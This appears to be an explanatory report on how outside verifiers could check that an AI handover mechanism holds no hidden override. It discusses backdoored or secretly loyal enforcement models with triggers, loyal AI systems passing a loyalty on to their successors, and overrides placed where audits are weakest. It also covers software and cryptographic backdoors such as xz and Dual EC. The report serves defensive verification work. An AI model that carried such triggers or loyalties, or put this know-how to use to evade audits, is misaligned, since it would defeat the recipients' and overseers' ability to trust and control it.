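# Verifying that an AI handover mechanism contains no hidden override or backdoor

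## The handover mechanism, the promise it carries and who must check it

A handover mechanism uses software, cryptographic keys, hardware and procedures to move control of an advanced AI system from the organisation that holds it to other parties, on agreed terms and without that organisation's further consent. It is needed when a single project gets far ahead in AI, and other states or the public tolerate its lead only because it has promised to give up control later. By the time the promise falls due, the project may be strong enough to ignore a court or a treaty. A mechanism that works without the project's cooperation would prevent it from refusing to hand over control.

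The project builds the mechanism that has to bind it. It writes the code, trains the models and orders the chips. A project that wanted to be able to back out could leave itself a hidden override, meaning any undisclosed way to stop, delay, reverse or bypass the handover. The recipients, the parties to whom control is to pass, therefore need a verifier, someone outside the project who checks the mechanism on their behalf or the public's. This check is necessary even if the project's leaders are sincere, because they can lose their posts, and their successors would inherit any override that somebody had left in place.

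### Three forms, and an override in each

A handover usually transfers a set of model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A spare copy is therefore the simplest override, whatever form the handover mechanism takes.

One form of the mechanism is an enforcement model, a trained model that assesses whether the agreed handover conditions hold and issues the commands that transfer access. Unlike a fixed rule, it can deal with cases that the drafters did not foresee. But nobody can read its rules from its weights the way a programmer reads source code, so it could contain a hidden backdoor, a concealed way around a system's normal controls. In ordinary software a backdoor might be an extra password in the login code, while in a trained model it is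 a response to a trigger, an input or situation that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. An enforcement model could apply the terms correctly in every test and still rule that the conditions have not been met whenever a certain phrase appears in a document. It could also have a secret loyalty, an intended but undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests, which might not need a phrase to activate it.

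In a split-key scheme, the project encrypts the weights so that only a key can restore them, then divides the key into shares that go to several parties. The parties must combine a minimum number of shares, called the threshold, before they can use the key. Outsiders can check the mathematics of such a scheme, so an override would more likely rely on something outside the mathematics, such as a copy of the key from before the split, several shares secretly held by the same party, or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

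A hardware lock is a chip or device that physically permits or blocks use of the AI according to fixed rules, for instance by refusing to run the weights after a certain date unless the recipients have authorised it. The lock has to tell genuine instructions from forged ones, which it can do with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight out of billions gives a completely different hash, and designers choose hash functions for which finding two files with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computing. A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner of the private key signed exactly that file. An override in the lock could be very small, such as a second public key in the chip's built-in software whose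 matching private key the project has kept. The lock's rules would then treat the project's orders as genuine.

A matching hash shows that the file on the machine is the file the verifier inspected, and a valid signature shows whose key approved it. Neither is evidence that the file is harmless. If the project hid a trigger in the enforcement model before anyone computed its hash, the model will still match that hash.

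### The running example: nine founders, six shares

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a concrete design for a coalition of governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans can, and more cheaply. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone.

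MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards against that weight, because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI existed. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

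In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, he suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method of dividing a key, and concedes that the United States might not stand for the kill switches. A milder variant, which he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden, would have each founder own a fraction of the AI chips and be able to destroy only its own. (A cousin of this idea, "mutually assured compute destruction", appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040.)

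The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note describes all of this as an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

The proposal does not make control change hands automatically; the members would have to negotiate a transfer. This report's running example adds an automatic transfer on a set date, which MacAskill did not propose. In the example, the nine founders fix a handover day. Until then, the interim project runs the AI, with the United States holding a majority. On that day, control of the weights passes to a successor body, whether or not the interim project's managers still want it to. Six of the nine shares unlock the weights for the successor, an enforcement model determines whether the treaty's conditions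 hold, and locks in the data-centre chips start blocking the interim project's commands. This report calls the interim project "the project", and the successor body and the states behind it "the recipients".

A founder could block this transfer with its kill switch, and any four founders could block it by withholding their shares. Neither is a hidden override, since everyone knowingly agreed to both. The expert committee is another open weak point, because a late finding that AGI has arrived would delay any date that depends on it. The verifier has to look for hidden routes, and one obvious place to look is the development work, which MacAskill would contract out to one or more AI companies. A contractor would probably hold the weights in usable form before anyone encrypted them, and could have kept a copy.

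The treaty's wording needs checking too. In the body of the note, major decisions such as releasing the weights require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Since the United States holds 52%, it could in principle reach that threshold with the support of non-founding countries alone. This is probably a drafting error. Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and MacAskill, its author, expects many of the specifics to be wrong and has grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. A real treaty with the same gap would give the project an override that inspecting keys or chips could not reveal.

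MacAskill borrowed the interim-then-definitive structure from Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's history, as told in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar for Forethought, suggests that promises of this kind can be kept. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, with a guaranteed floor of 50.5%, and put COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, in charge of running the system. They also obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent settlement. Those talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States therefore gave up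 its dominance roughly on schedule, and its partners could see that it had, because vote shares and management contracts are hard to fake. An AI handover would be harder to check, because a secret copy of a set of weights is much easier to keep than a secret satellite network.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that AI could hold its makers to a bargain predates MacAskill's note. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems might make credible commitments and describes the practical problems with each. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a stronger claim in a 2022 report, since released as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argued that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a given set of goals for millions of years. Digital error correction would preserve the goals exactly, copies in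 many places would survive any local disaster, and AI systems could do all the work that now depends on people whose aims drift or differ.

That report presents a possible solution to commitment problems, in which parties who disagree about values jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. It also notes that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, with no other way for anyone to change it. A handover mechanism is supposed to have that property, and a hidden override would break it. If an enforcement system can preserve an agreed compromise indefinitely, it can also preserve a loyalty that somebody secretly built into it beforehand.

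In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compared a secretly loyal AI to a human spy who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They thought an executive at a leading AI project was the most likely person to install such a loyalty. In early 2025 they judged that doing this to a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by many people. They expected it to become easier as AI took over AI research, because one generation of loyal systems could then build the loyalty into the next with no human involved. A verifier who starts with the enforcement model's own training may therefore be starting too late, if the systems that helped train it were already compromised.

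### Why the party that needs the check is badly placed to make it

Shulman gave the fullest statement of the verifier's problem in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how two hostile parties could come to trust the same AI model. Shulman thinks this would be fairly easy in a technologically mature world, because the science would be in textbooks and each party could train its own model.

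The hard case comes early, when one state or company has a large lead and the others are deciding whether to sign a deal with it. Those behind have limited ability to assess the leader's system independently. They could assess it better if they had the software and trained weights, but the leader may well refuse to share them because they are the source of its bargaining power. Voters are in a worse position, since most of them could do nothing with hundreds of gigabytes of weights even if they had them.

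Having a copy of the AI system would not be enough to verify that it has no backdoor. Shulman compared the problem to checking commercial software. If Windows contained backdoors for American intelligence, the cybersecurity agencies of Russia or China could buy a copy and search it. They might find one and stop trusting American software, but they could not reliably find every exploitable flaw in a program that size. An AI system has the same weakness in the ordinary software that surrounds its neural network. The network itself adds another risk, because its makers may have trained it to behave normally until it receives a password that would never come up by accident. Shulman also pointed out that a saboteur could gain much more than with earlier military technology. Sabotaging some of Boeing's aircraft would be useful, but a code word that switched the loyalty of an automated army could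 give the saboteur control of a government. He added that states building AI together under a treaty will want to be sure that it respects the agreed terms and does not betray the whole project on behalf of one member.

He also argued that AI systems that refuse an illegal order are of little use unless they also resist being reprogrammed by the person who gave it. This applies to any enforcement model, so a verifier who is satisfied with the model still has to find out who can replace it.

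Wiblin suggested letting both sides inspect all the training data and then retrain the model from scratch to confirm that the same weights come out. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities into open-source projects, where anyone could read the code, and even a record of every edit and team meeting might not expose a careful deception. He granted that such records help a good deal, because each one is another place where the deceivers might make a mistake. He also offered other partial remedies. Each faction could have people it trusts present when the model is built and audited. Developers could try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it, through further training or by having several systems vote. The weaker party could also use its own weaker model to cross-examine the leader's, since checking an argument can be easier than coming up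 with it.

The problem of leverage applies less than usual to the nine founders, because the eight besides the United States hold shares of the key, and six of them could in principle agree to open the weights for a guarded inspection even over American objections. The gap in skill is harder to close. Davidson and his co-authors warned in Forethought's report that auditors may miss a secret loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the leading company's, or because detection needs more access to the model's internals and training data than they have. Better tools for finding flaws will help verifiers, although a project with a real lead will also have better tools for hiding them.

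### What a clean result is worth

In the Windows example, as throughout this subject, one working override disproves the claim that no hidden override exists, but a search that finds none does not prove it. An override disproves the claim whether the project planted it or an engineer left it by mistake, because the project can use it either way once it knows about it. The recipients may still forgive a mistake and ask for a repair. The claim covers every copy of the weights, every key and chip, and every input the enforcement model might receive, and the verifier has examined only some of these. A clean result should reassure the recipients only to the extent that the search would have caught an override if one existed.

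When the search consists of random checks, a short calculation gives a figure for this. Suppose that a verifier draws n items at random, each with the same independent probability p of failing inspection, and all of them pass. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If n random checks find no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 checks and 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were higher, the verifier would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3/n comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p.

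Inspecting a sample of chips limits how common tampering could be, but does not show that there is none. This matters for hidden overrides because a few tampered chips might be all the project needs. If the project's data centres hold 10,000 chips with hardware locks, and the verifier takes 300 of them apart and finds nothing wrong, up to about 100 tampered chips could remain. To have a 95% chance of catching a single tampered chip, the verifier would have to take apart 9,500.

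Random testing has almost no chance of finding a secret trigger. A password of twenty random lower-case letters is one of about 2 × 10^28 possible strings. If a verifier feeds the enforcement model a billion random strings and none triggers it, the verifier can say that fewer than about three strings in a billion would. That is correct, but the project's one password remains almost as well hidden as before. The calculation also assumes that the project cannot influence which items the verifier draws, and that a tampered item behaves the same under inspection as it would on handover day. A project with something to hide would try to violate both assumptions.

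## Stating the claim and listing every place an override could sit

A verifier cannot check the claim "there is no backdoor" as it stands. It doesn't specify a deadline for the handover or who might be helping the project, so the project and the recipients could both sign it and later disagree about whether anyone had broken it. The verifier needs a claim that a specific sequence of events would disprove.

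### Three states and what the project must be unable to do

In the running example, the arrangement is always in one of three states:

- **Project control:** the interim project runs the AI, and the agreed condition for handover does not yet hold.
- **Handover due:** the condition holds, but the project still has control.
- **Recipient control:** the successor body can run the AI, and the project can no longer command it.

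The treaty lets the arrangement move down this list and never back up. In words, the claim is that once the agreed condition holds, nothing the project and its allies can do on their own will prevent or reverse the transfer. To write it more exactly, let A stand for the project and its allies, d for the day on which the condition comes true, and T for the number of days the treaty allows for the transfer. Assume that everyone outside A does what the treaty asks of them. Then:

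For every plan A could follow, there is a day h ≤ d + T such that the recipients have control on day h and every later day.

This claim is hard to verify because it must hold "for every plan," and a rehearsal in which the project cooperates and control passes smoothly covers only one. Such a rehearsal is still worth holding, because a mechanism that fails when everyone helps will also fail when someone resists, but it is weak evidence about the other plans.

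The formula excludes blocking and reversal. In blocking, A keeps the arrangement in "handover due" past the deadline. In reversal, the recipients get control and A later takes it back, perhaps through an administrator account that the successor body forgot to close. Because reversal happens after the handover, a handover that goes perfectly on the day is no evidence against it.

A parallel capability needs a formula of its own. The official system could pass to the recipients and stay with them while the project ran a spare copy of the same weights somewhere else. The formula above would then be true, although the project had not given up what it promised to give up. So the claim needs a second part:

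Whatever plan A follows, A cannot run the weights, or a model derived from them, on any day after h without the recipients' permission.

This part is harder to verify, because it concerns every computer that A could reach and not just one known system.

The treaty must also set a maximum size for A. The founders chose a threshold of six of the nine key shares, so the claim can hold only if A has at most three, which leaves the other founders enough to open the weights without A. If A has six or more, it can open the weights without anyone else. In general, with n shares and a threshold of t, blocking takes n − t + 1 shares and secret use takes t. A higher threshold makes secret use harder but blocking easier; with nine shares and a threshold of five, both take five. With a threshold of six, the most the founders can claim is that the United States and any two other founders cannot stop the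 transfer by withholding shares.

A includes individuals as well as states. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that senior leaders of AI companies can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews, so the contractor's executives belong in A. The claim should also state how skilled A is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself. A state like that is behind the project in the running example.

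### How programmers check claims like this

Programmers already verify similar properties in smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and it can hold money and pay it out according to set rules. Money that nobody can withdraw is the equivalent of a blocked handover. Bartoletti, Lande and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying liquidity of recursive Bitcoin contracts*, built a tool that automatically checks whether funds could stay frozen in a contract. The toolset in *Developing secure Bitcoin contracts with BitML* (2019) can check whether funds can always be released, whatever strategies the participants choose, which is the same "for every plan" condition.

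*KindHML* (Bartoletti, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of Solidity, the main language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The tool looks for ways an attacker could put a contract into a state where a legitimate user can no longer do something the rules permit. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there. A verifier who can produce these steps has settled the dispute with the project. The same paper cites an analysis in which existing bug scanners could have prevented only about 8% of $2.3 billion in losses, largely because they look for familiar programming errors and not for breaches of what a particular contract should guarantee.

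A proof of this kind covers only the moves the model includes. To keep the problem finite, the BitML tool divides time into a limited number of intervals and leaves out most of what participants could do outside the contract. If a model of the handover omitted a bribed guard or a copied disk, the proof could be valid even though the mechanism contained an override. The verifier therefore needs a list of places where an override could sit, as well as a formula.

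### Disclosed powers belong inside the claim

The claim concerns what A can do, so a kill switch that everyone agreed to still counts against it, even though it is not a hidden override. The United States could use the kill switches in Forethought's design on handover day, so the claim is false for the running example as it stands. The verifier can see this without inspecting anything.

The founders could fix this by passing the switches to the recipients as soon as the condition holds. They could also adopt Finnveden's variant, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips, provided that enough chips and an encrypted copy of the weights are out of the project's reach. Or they could keep the switches and state in the claim that the transfer is certain unless somebody uses one. That is a weaker promise, but the recipients would know what they were accepting. If the founders left the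 switches out of the claim, the project could present any override as an emergency measure, and the verifier would have no grounds to object.

The list of possible overrides should also include less dramatic powers. For example, the draft treaty allows amendment by two thirds of the votes, so a bloc with that share could legally postpone handover day.

Blockchains have many disclosed overrides. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite a scan of 166 networks that found 16 with active functions for freezing users' funds and another 19 that could have added them with minor changes. They classify emergency powers by who can trigger them (a fixed set of key holders, a committee or a full vote) and by how much they affect, from a whole network down to a single account. Using a set of 705 incidents, they found that narrow interventions contained the damage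 about as well as broad ones, and slightly faster at the median. Crypto thefts are very different from runaway AI, but the result is some reason to ask whether a switch that shuts down one data centre would be enough.

Elem and Talmon also warn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, and mention that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. A power to pause the handover therefore needs a limit on the length of each pause and on the number of pauses. If the transfer takes up to 7 days and the project may call two pauses of 14 days each, then T = 7 + 2 × 14 = 35 days. If the project may renew a pause without limit, no value of T makes the claim true.

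### Contracts advertised as locked or unchangeable

SafeMoon, a crypto token launched in March 2021, reached a market value of more than $8 billion. Its promoters told buyers that its liquidity pool, the reserve that lets holders trade a token, was "locked", so insiders could not take the money. They had kept access and diverted millions of dollars, according to the IRS's *CEO of digital asset company SafeMoon sentenced to 100 months in prison* (2026). One of them, Thomas Smith, testified that the leaders were willing to use the pool for things that "were not emergencies", according to Protos' *SafeMoon CEO Braden John Karony found guilty on all counts*.

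Many contracts contain a more general power of this kind. Nobody can edit an Ethereum contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but developers get around this by splitting the program in two. A front contract holds the money, the records and the address of a second contract, which contains the working code. Whoever is allowed to change that address can replace the working code while users keep using the same front contract.

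Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, searched Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain and found 830,387 contracts whose code somebody could replace in this way. Somebody had replaced the code in 83,085 of them. Nobody had used this power in the other nine tenths, so a verifier who looked only at the history of changes would have missed it.

Reading the published code is not always enough either. Most people read contracts through websites called blockchain explorers, which failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts. For 319 contracts on Ethereum, the explorer displayed different code from the code that ran. These contracts kept one address in the standard place, where the explorer looks, but ran code from a different address. A comment in one of them gives a harmless reason for this, so the 319 are not necessarily all frauds.

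Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents connected with upgrades, involving more than $400 million. In 14 of them, with losses of $115 million, someone used an upgrade to insert malicious code. Most of those cases began with stolen keys, so they are better evidence of the danger of update rights than of abuse by owners. The clearest insider case is Meerkat Finance, which lost about $32 million in March 2021. The study lists it as a "rug pull", a theft by the people running the project.

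An owner can also build the override into the original code. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Squid Game token, which let its developers sell while blocking ordinary holders, who lost more than $3.3 million. The paper also reproduces part of another scam contract, in which a function that appears to calculate fees checks whether the buyer is on a list. The owner can add an exchange to that list at any time, and every later attempt to sell there fails, even if a test sale succeeded the day before. The paper's detection tool, which uses language models to compare a contract with a standard one, found on average 85.4% of the traps in its test set. It missed the rest even though the programs were public and followed a common standard.

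The usual remedy for update rights is a compulsory delay. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) found that instant upgrades were common in rollups, networks that process transactions in bulk and record the results on a main blockchain. It recommended at least 30 days' notice of non-emergency changes, so that users could leave under the old rules. The recipients of an AI handover have nothing to withdraw yet, so they need a veto as well as notice. Once the verifier has approved the mechanism, no update should take effect without their signature, and each one needs a fresh check. An alert after an update may come too late. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) studied thefts from bridges, services that move tokens between blockchains. In four of the seven cases with known timing, the thieves emptied the bridge within an hour of changing an owner, a signer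 or some other privileged setting.

### A correct program with a false report

The claim defines d as the day the condition comes true. The mechanism can't observe this directly and relies on what somebody reports. Let c be the condition in the world and m the mechanism's record of it. A correct program starts the transfer when m becomes true. If the project can keep m false while c is true, the arrangement stays under project control indefinitely, and a reviewer will find no error in the code. This is still an override, because A has prevented the transfer. If a treaty instead defined d as the day the mechanism recorded the condition, the claim would be true but would not rule out this override.

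Blockchain bridges have the same weakness, because a program on one blockchain cannot read another and must rely on reports of what happened there. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, even though auditors had repeatedly examined the contracts it ran on. KelpDAO had set the bridge to accept any message that a single verification service approved, and the thieves corrupted the data feed that service relied on. Ahmadvand and his co-authors count seven thefts by forged reports, which took $318 million in total, most of it from KelpDAO.

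Those thieves had to forge a "yes", a report of something that had not happened, but the project would need only a false "no", which is easier to produce because mechanisms normally treat silence as "no". It could disconnect a feed, delay the tests that the expert committee needs to decide whether AGI has arrived, or show the enforcement model only the documents that support waiting.

The founders could reverse the default, so that the transfer goes ahead on the agreed date unless six of them sign a statement that the condition is unmet. Blocking the handover would then take a public act by parties outside A, but it would also raise the risk of handing over too early, which could be serious if the condition concerns safety.

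Having several reporters helps under either default, as long as they are actually independent. Nine founders who all read the same project dashboard count as one reporter. Key shares need the same check for independence. The Ronin bridge required five of nine signatures, and it paid out exactly as its code specified because the thief held five keys. At Multichain, another bridge, one party controlled the entire signing system.

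### Where to look

Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 blockchain bridge incidents, 29 of which came from how people had set up the bridge rather than from errors in its code. In 21 of those 29, the weakness was visible in public blockchain records before the attack. This is encouraging for checklist-based verification, but the researchers already knew about these incidents when they wrote their checklist, and most of the attackers were outsiders. A handover mechanism will have fewer public records, so the verifier will have to collect much of the evidence.

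The table applies the claim to the running example. "Parallel" stands for a parallel capability.

| Place | What the project would keep | Evidence that would reveal it | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A command or setting that only it can use to stop the transfer | A path through the code that depends on that setting | Independent review, and a proof of the claim where possible | Blocking, reversal |
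| Compiler | A build tool that inserts the override into clean code | Different programs from the same source | Build the program separately with independent tools and compare | Blocking, reversal |
| Update rights | A key that can replace the program, or the power to appoint its holder | An account that can change the code without the recipients | List every such account; attempt an unauthorised update | Blocking, reversal |
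| Clock | Control of the time signal, so that handover day never comes | A gap between the mechanism's clock and outside clocks | Compare several independent time sources | Blocking |
| Inputs about the condition | Control of the reporters or their data | Late or missing reports; one supplier behind several reporters | Trace each report to its origin; rehearse with the project's feed cut off | Blocking |
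| Random number generation | Knowledge of the numbers behind the keys, so that it can recreate them | A generator that only the project supplied or could predict | Combine random numbers from several parties before witnesses | Parallel, reversal |
| Key copies | The whole key from before the split, or six shares held through friends | Unexplained backups; share holders with a common controller | Witness the creation and splitting of the key; investigate each holder | Parallel, reversal |
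| Chip | An extra circuit, or a second public key that the lock accepts | A difference between the chip and its approved design | Take apart a random sample | All three |
| Vendor signing keys | A supplier willing to sign altered software or false reports about a machine | A valid signature missing from the public log | Log every signature publicly; use several vendors | All three |
| Training data | Examples that teach the enforcement model a trigger or a loyalty | Data of unknown origin; gaps in the training records | Audit the records and repeat parts of the training | Blocking |
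| Model weights | An altered enforcement model to swap in after inspection | A hash that differs from the inspected model's | Sign a hash at each stage; test the model's behaviour | Blocking |
| Spare copies of the AI | An unencrypted copy, perhaps in a contractor's backups | Unexplained storage, data transfers or computing | Account for every copy; monitor large computing sites | Parallel |
| Power and physical custody | The ability to cut the power or keep the recipients out | Switches and guards that answer only to the project | Inspect the sites; keep a backup site under the recipients' control | Blocking, reversal |

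Banerjee and Aarne single out the swap in the "model weights" row. They recommend signing saved versions of a model throughout its development so that a later substitution can be detected.

Small doubts about each row add up. Suppose each of the thirteen places independently has a 5% chance of containing an override that the verifier missed. The chance that all thirteen are clean is then 0.95¹³, or about 51%. To be 95% sure of the whole claim, the verifier would have to reduce the chance of a missed override in each row to about 0.4%. Even that calculation is optimistic, because a dishonest project would put its override where the check is weakest. In the running example that is probably the spare copies, because the contractor had early access to the weights.

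## Checking the source code and the program built from it

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Either could contain an override. The verifier gets the complete source, reviews it, proves its most important properties, compiles it on machines the project does not control, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the program the project wants to install. If the hashes match and the compiler translated the source faithfully, the verifier's findings about the source also apply to the program. Confirming that the approved program is the one running on handover day requires separate evidence from the machines themselves.

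In the running example, the main thing to check is the release program. It collects the founders' key shares, records whether the treaty's condition holds, and sends commands to the locks in the data-centre chips.

### Getting all of the source

The verifier needs more than the files programmers normally edit, because build scripts, test data, outside libraries and the exact version of each tool can all change the finished program. An attacker using the name Jia Tan exploited this in xz Utils, a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker spent about three years gaining the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor. On some systems, part of xz is loaded by ssh, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. The backdoor replaced a function that ssh uses to check login keys, so anyone with the attacker's key could run any command on the machine.

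Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how he found the backdoor. Failed logins on his machines were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions for extracting it were only in the release archive, the package of source files that the maintainer published with each version and that many Linux distributions compiled. Someone who read only the repository would have seen odd test files but nothing that used them.

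Josefsson (2025) points out in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* that poor auditing of release archives against the repository helped the xz attack succeed. But simply comparing the two produces many false alarms, because maintainers routinely add manuals and generated scripts to the archive. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposed compiling the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. Harmless additions usually don't change the finished program, but the backdoor would have. Recompiling only the archive would have missed the backdoor, because doing so under the same conditions would have produced the same backdoored program with a matching hash.

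Malka's test would have worked only under certain build conditions. Freund found that the extraction script did nothing unless it detected a Debian or RPM package build (the two main Linux package formats) on a particular type of processor, with particular tools. A verifier who compiled both versions under other conditions could have got two clean, identical programs. The test builds therefore have to match the conditions of the real build.

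The founders can avoid part of this problem by requiring the project to build the release program directly from the repository that the verifier reviewed. This rule would have excluded the xz extraction script. But a dishonest project could put such a script in the repository, where only a reviewer would catch it. So the verifier should treat every file that nobody can read, such as compressed test data or a precompiled library, as a possible hiding place until the project shows how to recreate it from readable parts.

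Outside libraries add a lot of work. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps developers make their software independently checkable, summarised a study of 2,984 popular Python packages. Version labels matched 85% of them to the right point in their public history. For the other 15%, a reviewer would have had to examine more than 10.3 million recorded changes. A tool called VCAligner, which matches the contents of files instead of labels, cut that to under 65,000. The easiest solution for a handover mechanism is to use very few outside libraries.

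### Reviewing code that follows a bad standard

A reviewer can work backwards from the release command to find every piece of code that can send, withhold or delay it, and check who controls the inputs. This should find a secret administrator account or a setting that only the project can change. It would not have found the weakness in Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006, because a program could follow the standard and still produce numbers that were predictable to whoever had chosen two of its constants.

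Dual EC keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can add points on such a curve and multiply them by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working out which number somebody multiplied by is impractical. In each round the generator computes:

new s = x(s × P)

output = x(new s × Q), with the first 16 bits removed

Here x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point s × Q, where s is now the updated secret. Multiplying by d gives:

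d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The horizontal coordinate of s × P is the generator's next secret number. Anyone who learns this number can predict all later outputs and any encryption keys made from them.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The standard did not explain where P and Q came from, and the US National Security Agency had been closely involved in writing it. Nobody has publicly shown that the agency knows d. But in 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST told people to stop using the generator.

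Neither independent compilation nor a proof that the code followed the standard would have caught this, because the program matched the source and the source followed the standard. Asking where the constants came from did work. Designers can answer that question in advance by deriving constants from a public procedure that leaves them no freedom to choose. The standard included an optional method for generating new points in a way others could check.

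Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with its own Q. The company said this was safe because a second generator scrambled the output before anyone saw it, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. In 2012 somebody replaced Juniper's Q with another, which would have let anyone who knew the matching d decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its first repair restored the old Q, whose origin it had not explained either.

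More of the verifier's checks would have helped here. A reviewer comparing one version with the next would have seen that a long constant had changed for no stated reason. An attempt to prove that all output passed through the second generator would have failed and exposed the programming error. Compiling the source independently would have helped only if the intruder had altered the compiled program but not the source.

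The verifier should list every built-in key, curve point and other unexplained number in the release program, and find out who chose each one and how, because nine founders could all approve the same flawed standard in good faith.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Reviewers get tired and miss things, and tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. A machine-checked proof covers all of them. Someone writes a specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program may do, and then a proof that the program never does anything else. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. In symbols, the result is:

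behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving its correctness in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The proof rules out common kinds of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and any backdoor in the proved C code that would make the kernel depart from its specification. Later proofs showed that the specification itself keeps programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission.

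The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as documented, and that a small amount of start-up code and hand-written machine-level code was right. Researchers later removed the compiler assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled kernel matched its C source. The proof still assumes that the chip matches its manual, so a chip with an extra circuit could bypass the kernel's rules without invalidating the proof. The proofs also leave out timing, so one program might still pass information to another by making it run slower or faster.

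The specification is the hardest assumption for recipients to check, because no proof can show that it describes what they want. If it allows "an authorised administrator" to postpone the transfer, a program that lets the administrator do so can still be proved correct. A specification can also be too weak. Suppose the founders prove only that the release program never gives control to anyone except the recipients. A program that does nothing satisfies that rule but leaves the project in control forever. The founders also need to prove the first part of the formal claim, that the transfer eventually happens. Because the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, the recipients' own experts should write the specification or at least agree to each sentence in it.

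### Building it again and comparing

Two people who compile the same source often get different programs, even if neither has tampered with anything. The compiler may insert the date, record a folder name, or process files in a different order, so the hashes don't match. A reproducible build removes this variation, so the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical file. The verifier can then compile the source independently and compare the result with the released program. Any difference, even of one bit, needs an explanation.

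Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, announced in May that its software would now keep new packages out of the next release if nobody could reproduce them, and would block updates that made existing packages unreproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). In test builds of that release for ordinary PCs, the Reproducible Builds project found that 36,485 packages (95.4%) were reproducible and 1,256 (3.3%) were not. Most of the rest failed to compile.

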